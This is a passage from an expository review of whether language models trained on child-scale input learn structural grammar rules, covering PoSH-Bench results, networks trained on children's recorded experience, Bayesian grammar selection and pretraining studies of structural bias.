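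| Questions | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that all four scores at 10 million words are significantly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They take this as evidence that a transformer can learn such rules from indirect evidence alone. The LSTMs did better than the transformers on islands at 10 million words, scoring 74.7 percent, but were not reliably above chance on reflexives or "wanna".

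### What lies behind "above chance"

The averages combine pairs of very different difficulty, and a 5-gram model does well on some of them. The next table shows scores for each of the nine types of pair. The 10-million-word scores are again for models trained on text without decisive sentences.

| Type of pair | Transformer, 10 million | 5-gram, 10 million | Transformer, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
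| Island: clause with "after", "before" and so on | 73.5 | 72.4 | 94.3 |
| Island: relative clause | 37.4 | 25.6 | 65.4 |
| Island: clause with "whether" or "who" | 93.7 | 76.8 | 84.9 |
| Question: "the man who did read the book" | 61.5 | 61.6 | 57.7 |
| Question: "the man who the boy did see" | 54.0 | 60.2 | 47.9 |
| Question: "the man the boy did see" | 51.5 | 60.4 | 50.0 |
| Reflexive: own clause | 61.0 | 40.4 | 91.1 |
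| Reflexive: c-command | 44.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 77.4 | 92.1 |

**Questions.** The 5-gram model averaged 60.7 percent on questions, and the transformers averaged 55.7 percent. The 5-gram model can't connect the auxiliary at the front of a question with a verb beyond the relative clause, so the transformers' lower score is no evidence that they learned the structural rule. The significance test also makes their score look more secure than it is, because the researchers treated the 1,500 question pairs as independent observations, although all of them came from six sentence templates. The three transformers' scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and a test that counted each network as one observation would not reach the usual 5 percent threshold.

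Restoring the decisive questions to the training text made almost no difference. The unfiltered 10-million-word corpus contains about 3,000 of them, and transformers trained on it scored 55.0 percent. Because the transformers failed both with and without these questions, the result doesn't show that they can learn the rule without them. The design can learn the rule, since the original GPT-2 reached 78.7 percent. In their summary, Yang and colleagues list questions among the rules for which child-like text is better, but transformers trained on Wikipedia did somewhat better on questions, scoring 61.0 percent at 10 million words and 60.4 at 100 million.

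**Reflexives.** The improvement with more text came mostly from pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself", where the nearest-noun rule also gives the right answer. The c-command pairs follow two patterns:

The boy said that John's sister likes herself.

The girl said that the man who saw the woman likes himself.

Choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer for the first pattern and the wrong one for the second. If the two patterns are equally common, a learner using this rule would score about 50 percent on these pairs and close to 100 on most of the others. The transformer trained on 100 million words scored 55.1 and 91.1, about what this linear rule would produce. In both patterns, two of the three people mentioned are of the wrong gender, which may be why the smaller network did worse than chance.

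**Islands.** Here the benchmark compares sentences such as these:

Who did he trust after seeing Jack?

\*Who did he trust Jack after seeing?

What did Ruth who helped the girl like?

\*What did Ruth who helped like the girl?

In the first pair, the grammatical sentence ends in an ordinary phrase, "after seeing Jack", while the faulty one breaks off after "seeing". In the second pair, the faulty sentence has the ordinary ending, "like the girl". A learner that relied only on how well neighbouring words fit together would tend to get the first pair right and the second wrong. The 5-gram model and the transformer trained on 10 million words both show that pattern. When the text contained no decisive sentences, the score on relative clauses was only 41.6 percent even at 50 million words.

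The score of 65.4 percent at 100 million words is better evidence of an island constraint, but that is more text than a five-year-old has heard. PoSH-Bench also lacks matching sentences without a filler, which would help show whether a model has learned the constraint or just assigns low probability to certain endings. In stricter tests, Chang and colleagues found that networks trained on 10 to 100 million words often failed to capture island constraints fully.

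**"Wanna".** The highest score at 10 million words is the hardest to interpret. Yang and colleagues compared question words, as in "When do you wanna laugh?" and "\*Who do you wanna laugh?", rather than "want to" with "wanna", because "want to" is much more frequent in all the corpora. A network could pass by learning that "laugh" takes no object and so leaves no place for "who", without learning anything about contraction. It would then also give a low score to the grammatical "Who do you want to laugh?" Scoring both question words with both "want to" and "wanna" would separate knowledge of contraction from knowledge of the verb.

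The 5-gram model did as well as the transformer at 10 million words. With 50 million words of training text, it scored 74.6 percent when the text was filtered and 5.8 percent when it was not, although the filter did not target "wanna". Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia, where "wanna" is rare, scored only 25.6 percent. These differences suggest that the scores depend heavily on which words happen to occur together.

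Noh and Song (2026), in *Do BabyLMs Wanna Learn Wanna Contraction?*, tested the rule more directly. Using material from CHILDES, they contrasted questions about the object, where contraction to *wanna* is possible, with questions about the subject, where it isn't. They also varied how common the verbs were. They describe the result as "limited and conditional learnability".

### Three added biases

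Since plain networks learned so little about some of these rules, Yang and colleagues tried giving them a bias. They used the smaller transformer and 10 million words of text, and tested three changes:

- **Brackets first.** The network spends its first 2,000 training steps on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. It then moves on to English, having already practised linking items that may be far apart.
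- **Tree-guided attention.** Software analyses which words in each training sentence depend on which others. Training then encourages the network to attend to words that are close in that structure, even if they are far apart in the sentence.
- **A fading preference for recent words.** This imitates the idea that a child's limited memory helps at first by hiding complicated sentences. The network subtracts a penalty from the attention score of each earlier word, equal to its distance multiplied by 0.6ᵗ, where t grows with each pass through the text. When t is 1, a word ten places back keeps about 1/400 of the weight it would otherwise have. When t is 10, it keeps about 94 percent.

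On three broader collections of minimal pairs, including BLiMP and Zorro, tree guidance helped most, followed by the fading preference. The gains on PoSH-Bench were smaller and less consistent. Tree guidance helped with questions and reflexives but not with islands. Combining the bracket training with the fading preference did help with islands.

A nativist might expect one bias toward structure to improve the learning of all four rules, but none of these biases did. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers tested only one network size and one amount of text, and used different training settings for different biases. Tree guidance also relies on grammatical analyses of the training sentences, which no child receives. Its success with questions therefore resembles that of McCoy and colleagues' network, which received the phrase structure of every sentence.

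### Comparing the networks with children

Yang and colleagues set their results beside earlier experiments with children. The ages are in years and months.

| Rule | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Islands: clause with "after" and so on | 67% (3) | 78% (4) |
| Islands: relative clause | 55.3% (3–4) | 92.5% (4–5) |
| Questions | 38% (3;2–4;7) | 80% (4;7–5;11) |
| Reflexives | 57.5% (4–4;6) | 89.4% (6–6;6) |

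Children reach about 90 percent accuracy on reflexives by age six, while the transformers were still below 75 percent after 100 million words. Yang and colleagues conclude that children learn more efficiently. They suggest that the input may contain structure that present networks can't exploit, or that children may bring more than statistical learning to the task. The results are consistent with both explanations, so they do not show that children bring anything specific to language.

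The scores in the two sets of experiments measure different things, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The children produced sentences or acted out their meaning, whereas each network chose between two sentences and could score 50 percent by guessing. The children also didn't always score higher. On islands with "after", transformers trained on 30 million words scored 85.6 percent and four-year-olds scored 78 percent.

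On questions, the difference in scoring hides most of the gap between the children and the networks. The younger children's score of 38 percent counts every question with an extra auxiliary or a false start as wrong, but the networks could not make those errors. They chose only between the correct question and the one that the linear rule predicts, which Crain and Nakayama's children never asked. On those two options alone, the children would score 100 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for a transformer trained on 100 million words.

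## Networks trained on the recorded experience of individual children

The text in PoSH-Bench comes from thousands of conversations, films and stories and is already divided into words. A child has to find the words in a stream of sound and decide, for example, whether someone said "a nice man" or "an ice man". The child can also see the speakers and often what they are talking about. The child hears everything once, in one order.

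Pooling speech from many families distorts the input further. Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026), in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, found that each household has its own stable mix of words, which scattered short recordings do not capture. A corpus pooled from such recordings represents an average home that doesn't match any individual child's. Two groups have therefore trained networks on what particular children saw or heard.

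### One child's head camera

The first studies used SAYCam, about 500 hours of video from three children who wore head-mounted cameras for one to two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months (Orhan, Gupta and Lake 2020, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*). Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, took 61 hours from one of these children, recorded from 6 to 25 months. They extracted 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, about 225,000 tokens. The recordings cover about 1 percent of the child's waking hours, and the transcripts contain 0.8 to 2.2 percent of the words the child probably heard.

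Vong and colleagues studied word meaning, but the problem resembles the one in Chomsky's argument. A child who hears "ball" in a room full of objects cannot tell from that scene alone what the word means, just as a learner who sees a blue triangle and hears "blick" cannot tell whether the word refers to the color or the shape. Some psychologists think children need built-in constraints to get started, such as an expectation that different words have different meanings. Vong and colleagues tested how much a network could learn by associating words with what was in view when someone said them.

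One part of their network turns a frame into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for an utterance. The similarity of the two lists, s, measures how well the frame and the utterance match. In training, the network has to match each frame to the utterance that went with it, out of a batch that includes utterances from other moments. In the usual form of this method, the probability it gives to utterance u for frame f is

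P(u | f) = e^s(f, u) / (sum of e^s(f, u′) over every utterance u′ in the batch)

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct utterance. This makes its representations of frames that show a ball more similar to those of utterances that contain "ball" and less similar to those of other utterances, so the mismatched pairs serve as a kind of indirect negative evidence.

The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures and recording which picture it matched most closely to the word. Guessing would score 25 percent. They first used frames from the child's own video, covering 22 kinds of object or scene, and then new pictures of 64 kinds of object on a white background, like those in laboratory studies of infants.

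| Network | Child's own video (%) | New pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's frames and utterances | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| The same, with frames and utterances paired at random | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| The same, with an untrained vision part | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Trained directly on labelled frames | 81.6 | 90.7 |

Pairing words with images at random reduced the score to chance, so the network's knowledge came from which words went with which images. On the child's own video, it scored within about five points of CLIP. Its knowledge did not transfer well to new pictures, where it scored above 50 percent on only 16 of the 64 kinds. Some of the words, such as "kayak" and "pizza", had appeared just three times in the training data.

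The network failed on "hand" because adults mostly talked about hands while the child was playing with sand, so it linked the word to sand. Both meanings fitted the sample, and association alone wasn't enough to distinguish them. A fuller record of the child's life would presumably have included hands without sand. According to Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, Brenden Lake, one of the researchers, noted that the words that were easy for the network are not the ones children learn fastest.

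The network also had advantages that a child lacks. The transcripts marked where each word began and ended, and the network was trained on them repeatedly. The camera pointed wherever the child turned, so the child had already partly selected what mattered. Still frames probably make verbs hard to learn, and the tests covered only nouns. The linguist Eva Portelance told Scientific American that children also begin to grasp verbs, structure and abstract concepts from their own experience. The study did not show that a network could do this.

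Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used automatic transcription to get about seven times as much training data, and built training and test sets for all three SAYCam children. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) uses a network that learns from video and was first trained on 194 hours from the same child. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) examines the assumption behind all this work, that what infants see matches what they hear.

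### Eight children recorded almost continuously

A head camera worn for an hour or two a week misses nearly all the speech a child hears. Uri Hasson's group at Princeton therefore put cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day. The project, First 1,000 Days, ran from February 2022 to May 2025 and followed 17 infants. Families could have any recording deleted, and the children can delete theirs when they turn 18.

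Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, trained a separate network for each of eight of these infants. They released the study as a preprint in March 2026 and published it in *Science* that autumn. Software picked out the speech near each child and transcribed it, which gave 1,900 to 6,600 hours and 6 to 27 million words per child. Each network had three parts:

- The encoder assigns one of 512 labels to every 20 milliseconds of sound. It starts with random weights and learns by predicting the labels of stretches that the training program hides.
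- The decoder merges repeated labels and learns to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word.
- The dictionary stores sequences that the decoder has come to predict reliably.

The network learned from the speech in the order the child heard it. A simulated day contained two hours of speech in the early months, rising to eight hours from 14 months on. At the end of each day, the network replayed samples of earlier speech, mostly from recent days. The researchers meant this to imitate the way a sleeping brain reactivates recent memories. Each week, they tested each network on the following week's speech, which it had not yet learned from.

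The most detailed results are for a girl referred to as Coral. By about 15 simulated months, her network had units that reliably picked out 38 of the 39 English phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words such as "pat" and "bat". The missing one, the middle sound of "measure", was too rare in her input. Each of the eight networks learned between 36 and 38 phonemes.

A word counted as learned once the network had correctly predicted its sounds in 15 places. The researchers compared the networks' learned words with parents' monthly reports of which of 649 common words their child understood. Coral understood 97 of the words at 12 months. By 24 months she and her network had both learned nearly all of them, although parents stopped reporting comprehension at 16 months and Coral's later figures are extrapolated from a fitted curve. Across the eight pairs, child and network reached the same share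 of the list an average of 22 days apart. Coral's network learned thousands of words in total, most of them not on the list.

### Less speech and less replay

The network learned none of the 649 words by 24 months when it was trained on 10 percent of Coral's daily speech input, slightly less than an hour. With 30 percent it learned 80 of them, and with 70 percent it learned about nine-tenths as many as with all of it. The amount of speech mattered even more for rarer words. With words beyond the list included, half the input gave only 19 percent of the full vocabulary.

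Raviv and colleagues conclude that only dense recordings let a network match a child. But their full input came to roughly 10 million words a year, close to the figure for Hart and Risley's professional families and more than twice the average that Gilkerson and colleagues recorded. Thirty percent of it is about 3 million words a year. Some of the Denver children in Gilkerson's study heard less than that and presumably still learned to understand everyday words. The comparison is rough, because the counting methods differ and the researchers chose the network's settings for the full input. Still, it suggests that the network needs more speech than a child does.

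Vong and colleagues' network learned some nouns from about 1 percent of a child's language input, while Coral's network learned no words from 10 percent. The two tests differ, but one likely reason for the different results is that a transcript is already divided into words, whereas Coral's network had to find its own units in the sound before it could learn any.

Replay mattered as much as the amount of speech. Coral's network struggled to learn words with one to five passes over each day's quantity of speech, and needed about 25 to 30 to keep up with her. The BabyLM organizers, by comparison, capped reading at about ten passes. At eight hours of speech a day, 25 passes means 192 hours of replay. To fit that into 12 hours of sleep, a child would have to replay speech at 16 times normal speed. The researchers cite evidence that brains reactivate experience during sleep and that sleep helps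 infants generalize new word meanings, but this does not show that infants repeat what they hear on anything like this scale.

Replay adds no new sentences, so it matters little to whether the input is sufficient. A memory that repeats recent experience would also be a general-purpose mechanism. But replay weakens the network as an account of how children learn, since nobody has shown that children need so much repetition.

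### How much of the match came from the settings

The researchers chose three settings separately for each child, using that child's own vocabulary curve. One was how often the network adjusted its weights. The encoder needed about 100,000 adjustments to become stable, and the researchers timed this to the age at which the child understood 50 words:

adjustments per hour = 100,000 / (hours of speech heard by that age × number of passes)

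If a child understands 50 words after 1,000 hours of speech, a network trained with 25 passes makes four adjustments an hour. If another child takes 2,000 hours, that child's network makes only two an hour and so learns more slowly. The researchers tied a second setting, which controlled when the decoder began to learn at full speed, to the age at which the child knew about half the listed words. The third setting was the number of passes, which they chose from 25, 30, 35 and 40 to give the best match.

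The children reached the halfway point at ages from about 12 to 22 months, and each network reached it at nearly the same age as its child. Much of that agreement comes from the settings. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* ("AI lived two years as a child and didn't learn a word"), a Russian news article on the study, that networks with identical settings learned at almost the same pace, although the children did not. So differences in what the children heard seem to explain little of the variation in when they learned words. The researchers interpret the settings as differences between the learners themselves, which is possible, but they did not measure those differences independently of the vocabulary they were trying to explain.

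Some of the results depend less on this fitting. The settings do not specify which sounds English has, yet all eight networks identified nearly all of them. Raviv and colleagues also report strong agreement in the order nouns were learned, though almost any learner would tend to learn common words first. The networks' vocabulary curves only partly matched the children's in steepness, because the networks started a little later and then learned faster.

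### What the input was sufficient for

The abstract of the preprint concludes that "everyday environments provide sufficient structure for language acquisition". The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, partly because the networks were never given the original recordings, which contained background noise, echoes and overlapping speech. Instead, the researchers had a speech synthesizer read the transcripts aloud in eight adult female voices for each home, one of them modelled on the mother's. This removed the noise, but also the natural intonation that might help a child. The networks began with no knowledge of English, but the software that turned muffled household talk into clean sentences already had that knowledge. A child has to extract sentences from such talk while still learning the language.

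The scoring also gave the networks some help, because the researchers used the transcript to mark where each word began when they checked whether a network had predicted it. The results therefore show that the sounds within words became predictable, but not that a network could have divided running speech into words by itself.

The comparison with parents' reports also involves two different kinds of knowledge. Coral's parents reported that she understood "ball", whereas the network trained on her recordings could only predict the word's sounds. Vong and colleagues' network could link "ball" to the right picture, but only after a transcript had separated the word from those around it.

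Neither study tested grammar, and Raviv and colleagues leave syntax to future work. Like Frank's vocabulary data, the results on words are compatible with both nativism and empiricism. The phoneme result shows that a learner that starts without boundaries between speech sounds can find most English phonemes in clean speech. This bears on the separate nativist idea that infants are born with some of these boundaries, but not directly on whether children need a language-specific bias to learn which auxiliary to move.

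The recordings could still help answer that question. The largest First 1,000 Days transcript, with 27 million words from one child's home, would contain about 5.4 million utterances at five words per utterance. That is about 80 times as many as Legate and Yang searched for Nina and Adam together. At Nina's rate, about 1,600 of them would be decisive questions. If a search found no decisive yes/no questions, the true rate in that home would very probably be below one in 1.8 million. People would have to check the candidates against the original audio, because a single misheard word can make an ordinary question look decisive.

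## Can a bias toward structural rules be learned from data?

Recordings like these may eventually show that some children hear hardly any decisive questions. These children might still have learned to prefer structural rules from other sentences, since nearly everything a child hears is built from phrases. If so, only the last step of Chomsky's argument, that the bias is innate and specific to language, would fail.

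### A learner that chooses between kinds of grammar

The program that Warstadt and Bowman criticized for favouring English-like grammars was an early attempt to show that this could work. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, asked what an ideal learner should conclude from the speech of the adults around Adam, one of the two children whose transcripts Legate and Yang searched. Their learner chooses a kind of grammar as well as particular rules, and it starts with no preference among four kinds:

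- A phrase-structure grammar builds sentences from phrases that can contain other phrases.
- A linear grammar builds a sentence one word at a time, so it has no phrases to reuse in different positions.
- A list simply records every sentence pattern in the input.
- A one-state grammar lets any kind of word follow any other.

The researchers replaced each word with its class, so that "The boy is smiling" became determiner, noun, auxiliary, participle. They also removed ungrammatical sentences and the most complicated types. That left 21,671 sentences in 2,336 patterns, with no decisive yes/no questions.

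The learner scores each grammar with Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(kind, grammar | sentences) ∝ P(kind) × P(grammar | kind) × P(sentences | grammar)

The first factor is equal for all four kinds, so it has no effect. The second is larger for grammars with fewer and shorter rules. The third is larger for grammars that waste little probability on sentences Adam never heard. Negative logarithms turn the product into a sum of two penalties, one for complexity and one for poor fit, and the best grammar has the lowest total. These are the penalties for the best grammar of each kind that the researchers wrote by hand:

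| Grammar | Rules | Complexity penalty | Fit penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of patterns | 2,336 | 67,612 | 18,118 | 85,730 |
| One-state | 25 | 257 | 40,108 | 40,365 |
| Linear | 169 | 2,083 | 25,696 | 27,779 |
| Phrase-structure | 120 | 1,567 | 26,111 | 27,678 |

The list fits perfectly but is enormous, and the one-state grammar is tiny but predicts the sentences badly. The linear grammar fits slightly better than the phrase-structure grammar but is less probable overall because it needs more rules. A phrase-structure grammar describes the inside of a noun phrase once and reuses that description wherever a noun phrase can go. A linear grammar has to repeat much of it, with separate rules for a noun phrase before a prepositional phrase and a noun phrase before a relative clause. The margin of 101 is in natural logarithms, so the phrase-structure grammar is e¹⁰¹ times as probable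 as the linear one, a number with 44 digits. When a computer search improved both grammars, the margin grew to 311.

Phrase structure scored best only when the data had enough variety. The list scored best on the eight most common patterns, and the one-state grammar did on the 67 most common. Phrase structure always scored best with 268 or more patterns, and it also scored best on a single hour of conversation recorded when Adam was two years and three months old.

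The preferred grammar also allowed sentences outside the input, such as "Can eagles that are alive fly?", because it could combine its rules for simple questions and relative clauses. It did not allow "\*Are eagles that alive can fly?" The linear grammars allowed neither sentence.

Perfors and colleagues point out that their learner settles on the general principle before it has the detailed rules. Every sentence provides some evidence about which kind of grammar is best, but bears on only the few detailed rules needed to build it. A principle learned that early could guide all later learning, and an observer would find it hard to tell from an innate one.

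### Objections to the ideal learner

The result depends on counting each sentence pattern once, however often Adam heard it. When the researchers scored all 21,671 sentences separately, the best linear grammar scored better than phrase structure by about 10,000. They responded with a model in which speakers build some sentences from the grammar and repeat others from memory, such as "How's it going?", and the learner has to work out which are which. Under this model phrase structure again scored better, by 299, though the researchers could search only part of the possibilities. Someone who thinks children learn from every sentence alike can therefore still reject the conclusion, even if they accept the calculation.

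The learner also starts with substantial help, since it can represent phrase structure and receives every word already sorted into classes. Perfors and colleagues reply that neither amounts to knowing that language has phrase structure, and that people also use nested representations for family trees and plans. They do not model how a child would search through the possible grammars, which could be the hardest part of learning.

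Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky, make a more basic objection in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011). They argue that a theory of acquisition has to explain which meanings a string of words can have, not just which strings are grammatical. "Can eagles that fly eat?" can mean "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" but not "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", although that would be a sensible question. A grammar that merely allows the sentence does not explain why. *Poverty of the stimulus* (2012), a post on a mathematical linguistics blog, judges the criticism largely right and says that such models remain limited to strings.

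The criticism is a serious problem for the Perfors grammars, because they have no rule that relates a question to a statement. They also do not distinguish one auxiliary from another. "Is the boy smiling?" and "\*Can the boy smiling?" are the same sequence of word classes, so a grammar that allows the first must allow the second.

The comparison also left out the rule that Chomsky's argument is about. "Move the first auxiliary" is a rule for turning statements into questions, and a learner could apply it even after analysing the sentences perfectly into phrases. Perfors and colleagues plausibly expect that anyone who has discovered phrases will state further rules in terms of them, but their calculation does not show this.

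### The two-stage test

Neural networks offer a way to test the missing step, because researchers can teach a network one thing and see how that affects what it learns next. The test goes as follows:

1. Researchers train a network to predict words in a large body of ordinary text. This is pretraining.
2. They continue training the same network on a small set of examples of a new task, such as turning statements into questions. This is fine-tuning. Every example fits both a structural rule and a linear one.
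3. They test the network on decisive cases, where the two rules give different answers.
4. They repeat the last two steps with a network that had no pretraining.

If only the pretrained network follows the structural rule, it learned that preference from the pretraining text, because the fine-tuning examples fit both rules.

This shows that the network learned something useful in pretraining, but not necessarily a bias. A network trained on billions of words from the web has been given many questions like "Is the man who is tall in the room?" It may have learned the English question rule from them and applied it to the task. Showing a bias requires either a task that the pretraining text could not have taught directly or pretraining text that contains no decisive sentences.

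The best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used networks that are small by present standards. In *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman (2020) tested BERT, which had been pretrained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They trained it further on data that fit both a structural and a linear rule. BERT generalized structurally in three of the four cases (question formation, reflexives, and the tense of verbs in embedded clauses). It chose a linear rule for words like "ever", which need a suitable context, as in "No students have ever lived here."

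That same year Alex Warstadt and colleagues published *Learning Which Features Matter*, which largely avoids the problem of familiar rules. They designed 20 labelling tasks, which the BabyLM organizers later borrowed. In each task, the labels on the training sentences match both a linguistic feature and a superficial one, such as whether "the" comes before "a". Ordinary text does not teach a network to label sentences this way, so its choice shows which feature it favours.

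The researchers pretrained copies of RoBERTa on amounts of text from 1 million to 1 billion words. Even small amounts were enough for a network to detect the linguistic features when a task required them. The networks needed far more text to prefer these features to superficial ones, and the preference became fairly regular only in the original RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words. At 11 million words a year, a child would take about 90 years to hear a billion words and about 2,700 years to hear 30 billion. So a network may be able to use a structural rule long before it develops a preference for such rules, and the argument from the poverty of the stimulus is about that preference.

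In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Aaron Mueller and colleagues (2022) applied the test to networks that turn one sentence into another, as in McCoy and colleagues' task. They used question formation and the passive in English and German. Pretrained networks generalized structurally, while networks trained only on the tasks did not. The researchers noted that the successful networks were trained on much more language than a person encounters.

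Mueller and Linzen (2023) then varied the networks' size and pretraining text in *How to Plant Trees in Language Models*. A network's depth (its number of layers) mattered more than its width (the size of each layer), so the total number of weights alone did not explain which networks came to prefer structural rules. Networks pretrained on simple language, such as speech to children, developed this preference from about a tenth as much text as networks pretrained on Wikipedia or web pages.

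This is the most encouraging result for the idea that children learn the bias, but it is hard to reconcile with Yedetore and colleagues' experiment. Some of their networks had also learned to predict speech to children before learning to form questions, and they still favoured the linear rule. The two studies used different network designs and question data, and neither shows which difference led to the conflicting results. Mueller and Linzen also did not remove decisive questions from their training text, so it may have contained a few.

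### Which experience produces the preference

To find out what in the data matters, Tian Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Data drives unstable hierarchical generalization in LMs*, trained networks on different mixtures of artificial sentences. Sentences with deeply nested clauses, such as a relative clause inside the subject, pushed networks toward the structural rule, and simpler sentences pushed them toward the linear one. When the data contained both, the outcome varied between copies of the same network, and some copies switched back and forth during training. A network became stable only when it had fully adopted one rule.

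The finding seems to conflict with the advantage of simple text. Speech to small children contains few nested clauses, which on Qin and colleagues' account should favour the linear rule. Simple text might help for another reason, such as its small vocabulary, which gives a network more practice with each word. Until someone separates these factors in real speech, neither result can establish how children's input affects the rule they learn.

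The structure may not have to come from language. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Michael Hu and colleagues trained transformers on artificial symbol strings before giving them any natural text. Strings with nested dependencies, like matching brackets, helped more than others. A network with 160 million weights that was first trained on such strings needed a third less training data overall to predict English as well as one trained on about 30 billion tokens of natural text. It also did better on tests of grammar, and components that developed during the bracket stage were still necessary for its grammar after training on natural text. Earlier, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky found in *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020) that training networks on music or computer code improved their later modelling of Spanish.

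A bias learned from brackets or melodies would be general-purpose, since neither consists of sentences. But an experimenter chose the brackets because language is nested, and children get no such training. It is also unclear whether the benefit extends to the disputed rules when a model learns from about as much language as a child hears. Yang and colleagues found that, at that scale, bracket training helped with islands only in combination with another bias.

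Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, used a single stage of training but studied a preference that closely parallels one in people. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" and not "\*fluffy two dogs". Across languages, adjectives tend to stand closest to the noun, then numerals, then words like "these", whether they come before the noun or after it. The researchers cut every noun phrase with more than one of these modifiers down to a single modifier in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, then trained 15 networks of three sizes on the result. In tests with two modifiers, the networks gave the usual English order a higher probability in 70 to 76 percent of cases.

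The networks may put adjectives next to the noun because adjectives are more closely associated with particular nouns. This association exists in Wikipedia text, but it predicted the networks' individual choices only 52 to 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The preference could also come from a gap in the filter, which did not count "the" as a modifier, so the networks still saw phrases like "the two dogs" and could have treated "these" like "the". That would fit their strongest result, on phrases like "these two dogs", where the smaller networks scored 94 percent. It would not explain why they preferred "two fluffy dogs", or why they did worst on "these fluffy dogs", the kind of phrase on which people's preference is usually strongest.

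In an October 2026 study, Yamaguchi and colleagues came closer to testing whether a network learns a general bias or only facts about particular words. They trained networks on one language and then on English, with about 50 million tokens in each stage. The English text contained no sentences like "Dogs on the donkey play the cello," which can separate structural from linear agreement. In one condition, half of the first-language text contained such evidence, and in the other, none did. During the second stage, the researchers froze the network's inner layers so it could adjust its representations of words but not the way it combined them. The table gives the percentage of English agreement pairs that the networks passed, where guessing would score 50.

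| First language | No evidence in it | Evidence in it | Gain from the evidence if the languages share no vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0 | 61.5 | 0.8 |
| German | 52.8 | 54.5 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 51.1 | 52.1 | 0.1 |
| Japanese | 51.2 | 51.8 | −0.3 |

Some of what the networks learned did transfer, but the effect was small even from English to English. For the last column, the researchers gave every word a new code in the second stage, so that English became in effect a foreign language with the same grammar. The gain almost vanished. It returned to 5.8 points when the two stages shared just 1,000 vocabulary items. The preference was therefore tied to familiar words and fell well short of a general principle that language has structural rules. This limit would not hinder a child, who learns the whole of one language with the same words. The freezing may have made transfer harder,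 and the researchers do not draw conclusions about children.

### Childhood or evolution?

If a network acquires a structural bias in pretraining, an empiricist can compare pretraining to a child's first years, when the child learns from ordinary speech the bias that later determines how they handle rare cases. A nativist can compare pretraining to evolution, so that the pretrained network corresponds to a newborn and only fine-tuning corresponds to learning. On the nativist's comparison, the experiment supports Chomsky, because the network without pretraining learned the wrong rule.

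Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, defend comparing the training of large language models to evolution. They liken each adjustment of the weights to a small mutation and the need to predict text to the pressure of natural selection. They argue that a transformer's design is an "implicit nativism", because engineers built in assumptions about what kinds of patterns to look for. They conclude that such models provide no evidence about whether children learn their grammar or are born with it.

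Evolution can build in a bias that an animal needs only a few observations to complete. Berwick and colleagues describe an experiment on honeybees, which dance to tell each other the direction of food relative to the sun. The researchers let young bees fly only in the late afternoon. When the bees first went out on a cloudy morning, they danced as if they knew that the morning sun is on the opposite side of the sky, where they had never seen it.

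The comparison between pretraining and evolution has weak points, though. Mutations are random with respect to fitness, whereas a training program calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error. More importantly, pretraining uses text in a human language, which evolution could not draw on before languages existed. A bias learned from English sentences therefore cannot explain why English sentences have the structure they do. A network that learned its bias from brackets or music is in some ways a better model of an inherited, general-purpose preference.

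Whether a learned preference for structural rules supports empiricism depends largely on how much text the model was trained on. No child hears 30 billion words, so RoBERTa's preference, which appears after that much text, is no direct help to an empiricist. If a preference appears after 10 million words of speech to children, comparing pretraining to evolution is still possible but unnecessary. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also predict that a pretrained model should learn a new human language from little data but struggle with an invented language that breaks the rules all human languages share. This result would show that the model has a human-like bias, but not whether pretraining corresponds to a childhood or to the history of the species.

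### What a child-scale test would have to show

The youngest children Crain and Nakayama tested were barely past three, and American children hear 10 to 33 million words by that age. The pretraining and fine-tuning text for a network therefore has to fit within that amount and consist mostly of speech. Researchers would have to remove decisive questions from the pretraining text, as Yang and colleagues did for their corpora, and then check that the network still applied the structural rule after fine-tuning on ambiguous questions.

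Besides the network without pretraining, they would need a copy pretrained on the same amount of speech but without nested clauses, to test whether the nesting produced the preference for structural rules. If that copy also developed the preference, it would come more from the network's design or other features of speech than from the evidence that Qin and colleagues identified.

A network's reliability matters as much as its average performance. Every child learns the rule, so if one copy of the network in ten settled on the linear rule, the account would fail for one child in ten. The preference for structural rules should also hold for words that were rare in pretraining, since Yamaguchi and colleagues' networks depended on familiar words, and it should help with several rules at once. A network that learned to move the right auxiliary but still made mistakes with reflexives would have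 learned something about auxiliaries, not a general preference for structural rules.

If children learn the bias this way, it should depend on what they hear, whereas an innate bias should appear whatever they hear. If the bias is learned, children who hear fewer nested clauses should be slower to favour structural rules, and very young children might pass through a stage without the preference. That stage could be too short to observe if Perfors and colleagues are right that an hour of conversation contains enough evidence.

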